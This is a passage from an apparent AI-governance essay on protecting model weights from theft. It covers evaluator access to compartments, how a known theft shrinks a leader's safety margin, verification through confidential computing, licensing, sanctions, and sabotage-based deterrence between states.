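A lab with strict compartments would also have to decide how many of them an evaluator may enter. Someone checking an automated researcher needs to follow it from training to its daily work, and ISL5's ban on joining two top compartments could prevent that. If one in 200 people with access is a spy, as Dean estimates, a small exception would add little risk. Adding six evaluators to a group of 20 would raise the chance that it contains at least one spy from 10% to 12%. The risk would be greater if the same six people could enter every compartment, because recruiting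 any one of them would give a spy access to everything.

Evaluators could also help employees who want to report a danger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for whistleblower protection at ISL2 and above, so they don't treat it as a threat to security. Employees who could take concerns to an evaluator already allowed to see the evidence wouldn't have to choose between leaking it and staying silent. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for such conversations.

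### How a known theft takes away time

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as the first step towards controlling the pace of AI development. A lab or country can slow down more safely if its lead is secure, and Levin has given an example of how theft can make a lead insecure.

In his example, country X has a model that can automate 90% of AI research tasks. At full speed, X needs four months to train a much better model and another four to train one that is basically superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. Its rival, Y, has a fifth of X's computing power. If Y steals the model, each step takes it 20 months.

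X seems to have plenty of time, but it can't be sure how fast Y is. X thinks Y could plausibly take anywhere from five to 80 months to reach superintelligence. After a theft, X therefore has to allow for Y getting there in five months, while X needs eight. Y is just as unsure about X, and neither can verify the other's promise to spend half of its computing power on safety.

Without the theft, Y would take at least 12 months to build a comparable model. X would then have at least 17 months. It could spend more than half of its computing power on safety and still finish first, and it would have a year longer to negotiate with Y.

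Levin's five months is probably too short, because it appears to cover only one of Y's two steps. Counting both steps gives X at least ten months after a theft and 22 without one. Even so, a theft would cut the share of computing power X could spare for safety from 64% to 20%, if progress is proportional to computing power.

X feels this pressure only if it knows about the theft or suspects it. Otherwise, it might slow down, believing it has 22 months when it has only ten. Good security therefore helps partly by letting the leader trust its estimate of its lead.

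X and Y could use the extra time to reach an agreement, but each would want to check that the other was keeping it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes protecting weights from theft among the preparations that need to start early. If a model's weights can't leave a data centre, inspectors there can monitor every use of the model. They couldn't monitor a stolen copy running elsewhere.

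Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to learn about a rival's model without stealing it. Confidential computing could restrict a chip to running code that both countries have approved. One country could then test the other's model on that chip without seeing its weights, and confirm that it is the model the other country actually uses. This would reduce the uncertainty that worries Habryka, though existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

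### Other ways to discourage theft

A lab could make theft less attractive by selling rivals supervised access to its automated researcher. In the earlier example, better lawful help cut the value of a theft from nine months of progress to three, but it gave the rival the other six months for certain. A successful thief ends the year in the same place with or without this access, so selling it doesn't protect the lab's lead.

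A lab that licensed access to a rival would keep the same control it has over any other customer, though the rival could try to distil the model. Licensing therefore suits an ally or a domestic competitor better than a hostile state, which would still want its own copy.

Prosecution and sanctions instead aim to deter theft by punishing it. Linwei Ding's case suggests that the punishment can be modest even for an individual, and states are harder to deter. In the substitution model, when lawful channels deliver 40% of the value of catching up, an attempted theft brings a state 18 on average and costs it 2. If the victim's government identifies the culprit half of the time, the penalty must exceed 32 to make theft unprofitable. That is almost a third of the full value of catching up, and few sanctions are likely to hurt a major power that much.

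Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

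The threat could apply to a thief as well as to the original developer. A state can easily hide copies of stolen weights, but not the large data centres it needs to do much research with them. Sabotage could therefore reduce the thief's usable share, *s*, even after the weights were stolen, though perhaps not by much. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks on DeepCent after the theft do little damage.

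Deterrence by sabotage conflicts with strong lab security. It requires each state to be able to see how far the other's project has got and to disrupt it. If every leading lab reached security level 5, spies would learn less and cyberattacks would often fail, which could make a physical attack more tempting. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do want labs to keep weights away from terrorists, so a lab would somehow have to be secure against terrorists but still vulnerable to sabotage by a major power.

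States would also have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Automation speeds up research gradually, and even from inside Anthropic, METR could only roughly estimate the speed. A foreign government deciding whether to attack would probably know much less.
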